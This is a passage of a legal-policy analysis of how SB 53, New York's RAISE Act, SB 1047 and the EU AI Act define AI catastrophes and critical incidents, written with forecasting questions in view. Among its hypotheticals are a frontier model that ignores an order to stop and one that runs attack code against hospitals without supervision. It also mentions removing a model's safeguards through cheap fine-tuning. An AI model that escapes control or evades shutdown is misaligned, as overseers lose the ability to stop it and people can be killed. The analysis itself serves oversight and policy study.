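Both New York texts define a "person" as an individual, a company or one of several other kinds of body, the last of which is "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". That phrase is broad enough to include hobbyists who pool their computers to train a model. But the word "nongovernmental" excludes government bodies, so a government laboratory that trained a model far above the threshold would not be a frontier developer. If its model then helped to make a chemical weapon, the resulting deaths would not come from a catastrophic risk, because such a risk has to arise from a frontier developer's activities.

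Some parts of the incident definition, however, apply regardless of who developed the model. In the amended text (New York State Senate bill S8828), a loss of control that kills or injures someone counts as long as it involves a frontier model, and so does a theft of a frontier model's weights that leads to an injury. Either could involve a government's own model. A question about critical safety incidents might therefore resolve Yes because of a death in a government laboratory, even though no frontier developer had to report it.

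SB 53 does not define "person". California courts often presume that general words in a statute exclude public bodies when including them would interfere with government powers, but the law's purpose can override that presumption. It is therefore unclear whether a state university or a foreign ministry could be a frontier developer under SB 53, and a resolver would have no ruling to rely on. Legislators could have avoided this uncertainty by defining the term. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill on product liability for AI systems that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, expressly includes governments in its definition of "person".

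The original RAISE text also excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of large developers to the extent that they were engaged in academic research. SB 53's definitions have no such exemption. Its absence probably has little practical effect for now, because few universities can pay for a training run of this size, and the exemption would not have covered a university's commercial work.

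SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also exclude from "catastrophic risk" any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", even if a private company built the model. For example, a federal agency might let a frontier model run a cyber operation abroad without supervision, and the malicious code might spread and do $3 billion of damage to hospitals and ports. The damage would not count if the operation was lawful, but it might if the operation was unlawful. A resolver would have to judge the legality of an operation whose details were probably classified.

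The exclusion covers only the federal government, not state police forces or foreign armies. It also does not cover loss of control, which is a separate kind of incident. If the model had ignored an order to stop and a patient had died as a result, the death could be a critical safety incident even though the operation was lawful.

### Why the legislature chose these tests

According to an analysis written for the California State Assembly while SB 53 was under debate, a revenue test of $100 million would avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". The final law set the figure at $500 million. The computing test is also practical, because a company can estimate the size of a training run before starting it but can't know in advance what the finished model will be able to do.

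In its findings, the legislature treated catastrophic risk from smaller developers' models as a future problem. Given Anthropic's disclosure, a model below the threshold is not necessarily behind the frontier.

### Checking coverage from outside

A resolver may not be able to find out whether a model was covered. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, but the report doesn't have to state how much computing power was used to train the model. Its required contents include the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, a web address and a way to contact the company. A published report suggests that the company thinks its model is covered, though a company may also publish one voluntarily. If there is no report, the model may be too small to be covered, or the company may have broken the law.

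Outside estimates are a weak substitute. Nesov initially guessed that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold, and revised the guess after Anthropic's statement. The new estimate used different assumptions about number format, chip use, model size and the amount of training data. An error of that size changes the answer from Yes to No, and it occurred even though many people outside the company could use and study the model.

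Questions about unreleased models are even harder to resolve. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's figures included three internal models from August, September and November 2026, the last clearly stronger than anything the company had released. Companies need not publish a report on a model they have not made available to others, and the summaries of internal risk that large companies send to the state are confidential. If an internal model caused a disaster, the resolver might have only what the company or a court later disclosed.

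The yearly review of SB 53's definitions is meant to help, since ease of outside checking is one of its criteria. For the first review, the California Department of Technology considers public comments only if they arrived before 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic published its figures. But it must separately assess recent evidence.

The department's recommendations will not change the law unless legislators act on them. According to its digest, *SB 1047* would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power over the definition of a developer, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators replaced that power with the department's recommendations.

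The review is meant to ensure that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon in 2026 will be just as dangerous in 2030, when it may be far behind the frontier. An updated definition could exclude that model, which could improve the law but make it a worse test for catastrophes.

Lowering the threshold would recover some of the lost cases. 机器之心 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. With the threefold yearly gain assumed above, this tenfold reduction would offset about two years of progress. A capability test would stay useful for longer, but regulators could not apply it before training. A threshold based on pretraining loss would not solve the problem either. Kaplan found that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost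 the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, because reinforcement learning had improved the later ones.

The Governor of California proposed in November 2026 that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Wider duties would not necessarily widen the definition of a catastrophe, and a question that quotes the current text would keep the current threshold even if the definition changed.

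### A disaster below the threshold

A hypothetical company has $20 billion in annual revenue and has trained several models above 10^26 operations. It also sells a cheaper model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, including all reinforcement learning. A small group uses the cheaper model's expert help to release a pathogen that kills 2,000 people. A forecasting question is whether a critical safety incident, as defined in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, will cause more than 1,000 deaths before 2030.

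1. The cheaper model is a foundation model.
2. Its training used less than 10^26 operations, so it is not a frontier model.
3. The company is a large frontier developer because of its other models, but that does not make this one a frontier model.
4. Every kind of critical safety incident in that section requires a frontier model.
5. The question resolves No.

SB 1047 would have given the same result. So would the original RAISE text, unless the company had distilled the model from one of its larger ones for more than $5 million. The version of the definition in California's Labor Code has no computing threshold for models, so it could include the attack, but the question cites the other section.

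If the company had added 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning before the attack, the total would have been 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would have passed the test, though the deaths would have been the same. Since the company does not have to publish either figure, the resolver might not be able to tell these two cases apart. A forecaster would then have to estimate the chance of the attack, the size of the model and what the resolver will assume if nobody discloses that size.

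## Territorial reach and openly released models

A model can pass the computing threshold and still have no obvious connection with California or New York. Its developer may be in Asia, the people who misuse it in Africa and the victims in South America. Whether such a disaster meets a state's definition depends partly on place, and discussions of place often run four questions together:

1. Where did the developer build the model?
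2. Where did the developer make it available?
3. Where did the harm fall?
4. Can the state enforce its law against the developer?

An event can meet a legal definition even if the state can do nothing about it. Suppose a laboratory in Singapore trains a frontier model and sells access to it in California, and someone uses the model to kill 400 people in Kenya. A US court needs jurisdiction over the laboratory to fine it, and foreign courts generally refuse to collect another government's penalties, so California might never receive any money. But SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't depend on anyone paying a fine or reporting the incident.

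Enforcement matters more if a forecasting question relies on official evidence. AGORA's copy of SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports from developers but lets it choose whether to review reports from the public. Suppose American developers are responsible for 70% of qualifying incidents and report 90% of them, while foreign developers are responsible for the other 30% and report 20% of them. Leaving aside public reports, the official count would include 69% of qualifying incidents (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2).

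New York will publish a list that gives resolvers another piece of evidence. The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state, and the new office must list the companies that have filed. A foreign company on the list has in effect accepted that the law applies to it. Absence from the list is weaker evidence, because the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Over a year that is $365,000, or about 0.06% of revenue for a company with $600 million in annual revenue.

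### Place in each text

Both New York texts apply only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the same limit in the amended version. The limit depends on where the model is, regardless of where the victims are. If a company offers a model in New York and someone uses it to attack a city in Peru, the model is within the law's scope. If a group runs a model on its own servers abroad and uses it to release a pathogen in Manhattan, the model may be outside the law's scope, even if 5,000 New Yorkers die. A cyberattack on New York would be easier to include, because the model might be "operating" on machines in the state.

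This scope clause is separate from the definitions. A question writer who copies only the definition of a critical safety incident omits the clause, whereas a question about incidents "under the RAISE Act" arguably includes it. The amended act also exempts academic research at accredited universities in New York, but not elsewhere.

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put a territorial limit on only one kind of critical harm, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety "in the state". A power line in Nevada could qualify if California depended on it. A cyberattack that shut down Poland's electricity grid and killed thousands would not count under this item, though it might still be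 a critical harm under the item on crimes by loosely supervised models or the one on other grave harms.

In the engrossed bill for the Illinois law of July 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident don't mention Illinois. Only the duty to file a disclosure statement is limited to developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in the state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this condition as determining which developers are in scope, so it is easy to misread the law as applying the condition throughout.

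The EU AI Act defines its territorial reach in more detail. It applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based, and its recitals list direct download as one way to place a model on the market. It can also apply to a foreign AI system if people use the system's output in the Union.

The act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models and "having a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society. A widely used model could therefore carry a systemic risk even if the eventual disaster happened outside the EU. But a systemic risk, like a "catastrophic risk" under California's definition, can exist before any harm occurs. The act's term for an event is "serious incident". Its definition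 has no territorial limit, but it includes an incident that leads to a single death.

| Text | Test for the model | Test for the harm | Where the test appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | None | Effect in California, for infrastructure attacks only | Definition |
| SB 53 | None | None | Nowhere; courts would have to decide |
| Both RAISE texts | At least partly in New York | None | Separate scope clause |
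| Future of Life Institute model bill | Deployed to, sold in or accessed from the state | Or a resident harmed, or harm partly in the state | Liability section |
| EU AI Act | On the Union market, or output used there | Impact on the Union market, for systemic risk | Scope article and definition |

### State law beyond the state's borders

Because SB 53 has no clause defining its territorial scope, a court would have to decide how far its duties extend. California courts presume that the state's statutes apply only within the state. According to Aceves (2024), they set that presumption aside if the legislature clearly stated a wider intent, or if they can reasonably infer one from a statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history. The rule dates back at least to *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916).

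Courts tend not to apply a state law to conduct outside the state when the law doesn't address the question. According to the law firm Littler, the California Supreme Court found in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) that nothing in the wording or history of the state's unfair competition law suggested it applied to conduct outside California. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later cited that decision when it rejected California claims in a retaliation case. An employee of a foreign laboratory who relied on SB 53's whistleblower protections could expect the same objection.

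States differ on whether to apply a presumption against extraterritoriality. Dodge (2020), in *Presumptions Against Extraterritoriality in State Law*, counted twenty states that do and nearly as many that have rejected it in favor of ordinary interpretation. The federal presumption doesn't govern state statutes. State law can also govern harm abroad. Colangelo cites *Babcock v. Jackson*, a 1963 case in which New York's highest court applied New York law to an accident in Canada.

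Under SB 53, a San Francisco company that hides a Kenyan incident breaks a reporting duty in California, so a court could penalize it without applying California law to anything that happened in Kenya. A company that trained and released its model entirely abroad has a much better argument that the law's duties don't bind it.

A lawyer could argue that the territorial limits on SB 53's duties also narrow its definitions, because the law defines its terms only "for purposes of this chapter", and a frontier developer must then be someone the chapter can bind. The counterargument is that the presumption against extraterritoriality limits only a law's requirements, and a definition is not a requirement. SB 53 counts a "person who has trained" a frontier model as a frontier developer, without specifying where the training took place. The counterargument is stronger if a forecasting question quotes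 the definition as its own criteria. If the question asks whether an incident will occur "under SB 53", the lawyer's argument is credible.

The US Constitution adds another uncertainty. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine courts have drawn from Congress's power over interstate commerce, a state may not burden that commerce too heavily. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a16z, which invests in AI companies and so has a financial stake in the question, argues that some state proposals are vulnerable because their costs elsewhere far outweigh their local benefits. It recommends that states regulate harmful uses within their borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to invalidate a state law merely because it had large practical effects in other states.

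xAI, which has no Colorado offices, sued Colorado in 2026, arguing that the state's AI law reaches development and deployment entirely outside its borders, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. The company objects that the law applies whenever an AI system affects a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction happens, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* explains. The US Justice Department joined the suit, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reported an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a preliminary injunction.

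If a court ruled that a state's law reached too far beyond its borders, the ruling could end the duties in that law. It would not change a definition that a forecasting question had already quoted in full, but it could stop the official reports the question relied on.

### After the weights are public

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a model available to someone else for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing the weights allows all of these, so an open release is a deployment. Both laws exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and the Illinois bill also excludes access given mainly for research. A company could therefore argue that it had published its weights for researchers, but the argument would be weak if anyone in the world could download them.

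Under the incident definition, if thieves copy a frontier model's weights and someone is injured as a result, that is a critical safety incident. This part of the definition wouldn't apply if the company had published the weights, because nobody would have had unauthorized access. It's unclear whether a group that removed a published model's safeguards in breach of its license would have made an "unauthorized" modification, since the company had given it the file.

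A harder problem is who counts as the developer of a modified copy. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another group adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, enough for a frontier model if the original run counts. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the frontier-model threshold, and neither the company nor the group has done so alone. The modified copy could therefore be a frontier model without a frontier developer, in which case no disaster involving it would come from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

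The company's total might instead count toward the group's. SB 53 counts the original run together with any changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and "the developer" could mean whoever made the latest changes. The Illinois bill fits this interpretation slightly better because it omits the words about what the person has used.

If the original model was already above the threshold and the group made only small changes to it, the original company is clearly a frontier developer and the group is not. The New York State Senate version of the original RAISE text would have moved responsibility to someone else only if the company transferred all its intellectual property rights to the model. A company that publishes weights under a license normally keeps its copyright, so it would have remained the large developer.

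SB 1047 had more detailed rules. The California Legislature used the term "covered model derivative" for unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies. The results depended on the scale and cost of the fine-tuning. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, they would have been:

| Fine-tuning of a published covered model | Cost | Legal status of the result |
|---|---|---|
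| 10^22 operations | $10,000 | Not a derivative, on a literal reading |
| 2 × 10^25 operations | $20 million | Derivative; the original company is still the developer |
| 4 × 10^25 operations | $40 million | New covered model; whoever fine-tuned it is the developer |

The omission of cheaply fine-tuned copies looks like a drafting mistake. The list included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and other modified copies only if the changes were "unrelated to fine-tuning". Removing a model's safeguards can take very little fine-tuning, so the omission could have mattered a great deal. A court might have avoided the problem by treating the altered copy as a covered model in its own right, since its training still included the original run. The bill also required developers to protect against unsafe modifications, and its definition of modifications included both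 fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have covered only the copies of a model that the company controlled. But the bill would have barred the company from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This ban would have applied at release, when the company could still do something about the risk.

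Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The Future of Life Institute model bill keeps the original developer responsible for longer. For five years after releasing a model's weights, a developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment of that model or any model derived from it. If the weights were released on 1 March 2027, this rule would cover a disaster in February 2032 but not one in April. A victim of the April disaster could still invoke the bill's general strict liability rule, which has no time limit, but the developer would reply that the specific rule for open releases takes priority.

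The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), says the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the bill's text is broader. It applies that bracketed figure to the developer's training runs, not to the model that does the harm. A company that had completed one run of that size and later published a smaller but dangerous model could therefore be liable. The rule on open releases also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never properly defines.

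### The leading open-weight models

Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, make most of the strongest open-weight models, though Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. Meta and OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France have also published weights.

Outsiders can estimate the size of a training run if a company publishes two numbers: how many parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and how many tokens it learned from. The usual approximation is

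operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, had 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. Both are roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10^26. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, which is well below the American threshold but above the 10^25 at which the EU AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities.

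These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and their successors may have used far more computing power. When the Carnegie Endowment wrote about SB 53 in October 2025, outside analysts thought that only a few models of any kind had passed the threshold. More have probably passed it since. But according to Kaplan's December 2026 figures for Anthropic, most of that year's Claude models were below it, so a strong open-weight model could be below it too. If a new model's maker publishes neither number, a resolver would have little evidence of whether the model passed the threshold.

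### A foreign model and a disaster in a third country

A hypothetical company outside the United States trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights on an international download site. An unknown group in another country spends $10,000 on fine-tuning to remove the safeguards. With expert help from the model, the group makes a chemical weapon and kills 900 people in a third country, none of them American or European.

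| Text | Best argument for coverage | Best argument against |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publishing weights is deployment, and the definition names no place | The law presumably binds only developers with a link to California |
| Amended RAISE Act | New Yorkers can download and run the model | The altered copy was never in New York |
| Original RAISE text | The company's release "materially enabled" the deaths | The same scope objection, and a special test for harm by human actors |
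| SB 1047 | Mass casualties from a chemical weapon count anywhere | A cheaply fine-tuned copy is missing from the list of derivatives |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | An AI model contributed to more than 100 deaths | People, and not the model, caused the deaths |
| EU AI Act | The model was on the Union market, and deaths make this a serious incident | The harm had no effect in the Union |

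The case for coverage is stronger under SB 53, at least if the question quotes the definition. The definition doesn't restrict where the developer or the victims can be, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the attackers.

How the amended RAISE Act applies to an open-weight model depends on whether "model" means the weights in general or each separate copy. The act requires a report before a developer deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". That phrase suggests an altered copy is still a version of the original, which people in New York can use. If so, the scope clause excludes very little, because someone in New York will probably have run any popular open-weight model.

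The company would probably also have met the cost test in the original RAISE text. The test would have used US cloud prices, regardless of what the company paid at home. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, this run would have cost $200 million.

Under the Future of Life Institute model bill, an event can meet the definition of catastrophic harm without creating liability. The definition refers to "an AI model" and sets no location requirement, so deaths anywhere can qualify. Liability would require a link to the state, but one person there who had accessed the model would be enough.

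If the original training run had used only 3 × 10^24 operations, about the size that DeepSeek's and Moonshot's published figures imply for their earlier models, the disaster would not qualify under SB 53, either RAISE text or SB 1047, and the arguments about territory would no longer matter. It could still be a catastrophic harm under the Future of Life Institute definition or a serious incident in the EU.

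The effect on the coverage rate could be large. Suppose foreign open-weight models account for 30% of the chance of a catastrophe, and only a fifth of those disasters would meet SB 53's definition, mostly because the models are too small. If 70% of all other catastrophes would meet it, the overall coverage rate is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 55%

A resolver might not learn which model the group used. Anyone can run an open-weight model on private machines, so the company that published it may have no record of the group's requests. If investigators never find those machines, a question that requires proof of a frontier model's involvement will probably resolve No.

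## Information that is already public

Even if investigators recover the attackers' machines and find that a frontier model helped, the deaths can fall outside the definition. SB 1047, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act each have an exception for information that the attackers could have found elsewhere. The original RAISE text, in the New York State Senate version, has no such exception.

SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, excludes harm from information that is "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". AGORA's copy of SB 53 excludes risk from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that became the amended RAISE Act, repeats SB 53's wording.

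| Text | Who must be able to get the information | In what form | Sources that don't count as public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | An ordinary person, "reasonably" | Not stated | Covered models and their derivatives |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Not stated | "Substantially similar" | All foundation models |
| Original RAISE text | No carve-out | No carve-out | No carve-out |

SB 53's exception for public information is part of its definition of "catastrophic risk", so it doesn't apply to every critical safety incident. If a frontier model escapes control and someone dies, that is a critical safety incident even if the model used only textbook knowledge. The exception matters most when a person uses a model's answers to make a weapon.

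### Why the carve-out exists

California's SB 1047 was meant to hold AI developers responsible only for what the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* calls "marginal risks", meaning dangers that a model adds to what people can already find with a search engine. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, written while the bill was under debate, says that linking a user to the Wikipedia page for uranium should not count as helping to build a nuclear weapon.

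The idea of marginal risk carried over to SB 53. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after his veto recommended that policymakers ask whether AI models create risks beyond those of earlier technologies, such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also lists the carve-out among late changes meant to address opponents' concerns, so it was partly a concession to industry.

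Excluding public information also has a practical purpose. If developers were held responsible for every textbook fact their models repeated, they could protect themselves by making the models refuse ordinary questions about chemistry and disease. Students and doctors would lose a useful tool, while a determined attacker could still find the same facts in a textbook.

Forecasters have a similar need, since someone who asks about AI catastrophes doesn't usually want to count an attacker who used a chatbot where others would have used a search engine. The limits on computing power and territory aren't useful in this way for a forecasting question. The problems with the carve-out for public information are its wording and the evidence it requires.

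### The baseline

To decide what a model added, a resolver needs to know what the attacker could have had without it. SB 1047's baseline for this comparison changed more than once during 2024.

The state Senate's *SB 1047* analysis quotes an early version of the bill that did not mention public information. That version applied to harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The baseline for that comparison therefore included books, the web and any AI model too small for the bill to cover.

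A later revision added covered models to the baseline if they qualified for a "limited duty exemption" because their developers could give reasonable assurance that they had no hazardous capability. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator Zvi welcomed this change because he thought it could be absurd to compare a new model with a baseline of no covered models when an attacker would have access to everything short of the state of the art.

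The final bill dropped both the exemption and the "significantly more difficult" test, and relied on its causation rules and the public-information carve-out. Amendments in August added the words "ordinary person". Calvin, who worked for an advocacy group that supported the bill, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that these words made clear that information doesn't count as public if only people with highly specialized skills can access it.

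The final wording disqualified only covered models and their derivatives as public sources, so an answer from an uncovered model could count as public information. Zvi pointed out that uncovered models would grow stronger as computing became cheaper and training more efficient. He cited a rough estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations. At that price, a model trained with up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations would have stayed below the bill's other threshold, $100 million, and so would have been uncovered.

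Suppose that in 2025 only covered models can explain a difficult step in making some weapon, but by 2028 an uncovered model can explain it to anyone who asks. In 2028, an attacker gets the explanation from a covered model and uses it to kill thousands of people. Under SB 1047's wording, the developer could argue that the information was already public. The exception would therefore expand as dangerous help became easier to get, which is when forecasters would be most worried about it.

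This is already a practical problem for anyone who borrows the wording. According to Kaplan's figures, published in December 2026, most of that year's Claude models were below 10^26 operations, so they would probably not be covered. A resolver would have to decide whether anything an ordinary person could learn from them counts as public. It is hard to call information "reasonably" accessible if a model normally refuses to give it, but that argument is much weaker if anyone can download an open-weight model that has no working safeguards.

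SB 53 prevents this by disqualifying every foundation model as a source, whatever its size. The baseline can still change in other ways. If someone posts a model's answers on a website, the website is a source other than a foundation model, even though a model wrote the text. A specialized program that only designs proteins is probably not a foundation model either, so its published output could count. Scientists also keep publishing, so for a question that runs to 2035, more information will be public at the end than at the start.

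### The 2024 dispute over "ordinary person"

In the September forum post *My takes on SB-1047*, leogao (2024) explained why they decided to sign a letter supporting the bill after reading it in full and checking some legal terms with a law professor. Commenters disagreed about how much the bill's carve-out for public information would exclude.

One critic of the bill disputed the common claim that developers would never be liable for public information. The critic argued that they could be liable if an ordinary person wouldn't know the information, and that courts don't expect an ordinary person to know much. On this reading, the exemption is small because it covers almost nothing technical.

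A defender replied that the text refers to what an ordinary person can access, whether or not that person already knows it. Uncovered models had already made nearly all published knowledge accessible to ordinary people. On this reading, the carve-out is very large, and it would stop applying only if a covered model did something close to original intellectual work.

The defender was right about the word "accessible", but the drafters had no reason to add "reasonably" and "ordinary person" unless those words narrow its meaning. Someone who can download a technical paper but can't understand any of it has access to the file but arguably not to the information in it. Calvin's explanation of the amendment supports this narrower reading. Calvin did not say whether an uncovered model that explains the paper makes that information accessible, and the defender has a good argument from the bill's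 text that it does.

Another exchange concerned new material, such as a faked recording of a real person's voice. One commenter thought the carve-out would apply if ordinary people routinely used models the bill didn't cover to make such things. Another answered that a recording nobody has made yet isn't accessible anywhere, even if the tools to make it are. The same problem would arise if a model wrote new attack code and smaller models could have written something equivalent. Because Newsom vetoed the bill that month, no court had to choose between these readings.

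The critic also thought the underlying policy was unfair. A gifted teacher who explains bioengineering in online videos is not liable if one viewer out of thousands makes a weapon, so the critic saw no reason a developer should be liable for equally good explanations from a model. The defender answered that a model is more like a private tutor, who works with one student at a time and can see what the student is trying to do. This is a serious argument about liability, but it matters less for forecasting, because resolving a question Yes doesn't blame the developer.

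### What a resolver would have to find out

A resolver applying the carve-out to a real disaster would need to settle four matters.

| Matter to settle | Could public evidence settle it? |
|---|---|
| What information the model gave the attacker | Only if a company, a court or investigators release the records |
| What was public when the model gave it | Partly, from dated papers and web archives |
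| Whether assembling and explaining scattered facts produces a "substantially similar form" | No; this is a question of interpretation |
| Whether the carve-out applies to a model's actions | No; this is also a question of interpretation |

Records of what the model wrote are the most important evidence and the hardest to get. The developer may have none if the attacker ran an open-weight model privately. Police who recover a conversation about a weapon have good reason to keep it secret, and developers' incident reports are exempt from public records laws.

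Without those records, the resolver doesn't know what to look for, so the dates of published papers are of little use. Even with the records, checking whether instructions for a weapon were public means searching for them. Few volunteers on a forecasting site should do that, and a site that published its reasoning might direct readers to the material.

None of the texts specifies the date for judging whether information was already public. The sensible date is when the model gave its answer. If a resolver used the date of resolution, newspaper reports on the attack could make the method public, and the attack would then no longer meet the definition.

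Suppose an unsupervised frontier model copies attack code from a public website and runs it against 4,000 hospital computers. The better reading of SB 53 is that running the code is conduct, which the carve-out for public information doesn't affect. The law lists "conduct" separately from expert-level assistance, and the carve-out mentions only information. A lawyer could still argue that the harm came from public information, because the code was public and the commands a language model sends to a computer are also text that it outputs.

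When evidence is missing, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Courts often require the party that relies on an exception to prove it. A forecasting question has no such rule unless its author writes one. Suppose that among otherwise qualifying weapons attacks, the evidence shows that the information was public in 10% and that it wasn't in 30%, while in the other 60% nobody ever learns whether it was. If the resolver counts an attack unless someone shows that the information was public, 90% of the attacks count, compared with 30% if the resolver requires proof that it wasn't.

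### A trial with 153 novices

Resolvers might try to avoid these difficulties by relying on research into how much AI helps. In the most relevant experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) compared people who had internet access with people who also had AI models. The baseline of internet access is almost the same as the one in the carve-outs.

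They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned them at random to the two groups. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together modeled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody taught them the methods. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

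| Measure | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the cell culture difference came close (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture difference was significant, with 79.7% of the AI group succeeding compared with 62.5% of the other group. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

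So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but with the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

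An average of this kind can't show whether a particular success depended on AI. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people would succeed at a task with the internet alone, and 142 would succeed with the internet and AI. If AI never makes anyone fail, then 42 of the 142 successes depended on it, or about 30%. At the top of the estimated range, where AI makes success 2.62 times as likely, the share is 62%. A resolver who knows only that an attacker used AI and succeeded could use such a share only as a rough probability that the success depended on AI.

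Even if AI had no effect on average, some successes could still depend on it. AI might help 30 people who would otherwise have failed and mislead 30 who would otherwise have succeeded. The groups with and without AI would then have equal success rates, although 30 people succeeded only because of AI.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The participants had mid-2025 models and four hours of training in using them, and better models have come out since. But the trial left out the work of acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which could make a real attempt harder than the experiment suggests.

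The trial also measured something different from what the carve-outs require. The AI group completed the cell culture task about six days sooner, but reliable instructions for growing cells are easy to find online. A model can make people more successful by giving them public information faster and explaining it better. A resolver applying SB 53 might have to exclude that help, even though it would count as a benefit of AI in a trial.

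### Assembled information

Suppose a person with no scientific training spends six months asking a frontier model how to make a biological weapon. The model draws on about sixty free-to-read papers and manuals, none of which describes the whole process. It selects the relevant parts, resolves contradictions between them, explains the technical terms and corrects the person's mistakes. The resulting attack kills 700 people.

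Whether the deaths can count under SB 53 depends on what "information" means. If it means each separate fact, the exception for public information applies, because every fact was already public. The deaths can count if "information" means the facts combined into a usable whole, since nothing similar was available.

The second reading is stronger because the words "in a substantially similar form" would have little purpose if the availability of each fact were enough. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also contrasted a search engine, which can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can synthesize that information and guide the user. But its example was a previously unknown pathogen, which goes further than assembling published methods. A court could consider the committee's analysis but would not have to follow it.

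Calvin made a more direct statement about SB 1047, writing that the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers to make and release a bioweapon would be a critical harm. But this was an advocate's explanation, and the bill's text doesn't mention synthesis.

Small changes to the facts can reverse the results:

| What was available without the frontier model | SB 1047 | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
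|---|---|---|
| Sixty papers, none with the whole process | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| One technical thesis with the whole process | Probably counts, since an ordinary person couldn't use it | Probably excluded |
| A clear guide on a public website | Excluded | Excluded |
| An equally good explanation from an uncovered AI model | Probably excluded | Counts |

The thesis is the most troubling case for a forecaster. It might have been in a university archive for twenty years without anyone using it to hurt people. Without the model, the attacker couldn't have understood it and might never have found it. SB 53 has no "ordinary person" test, so the thesis probably makes the information public. The best argument against that is that a patient explanation with corrections is not "substantially similar" in form to a thesis.

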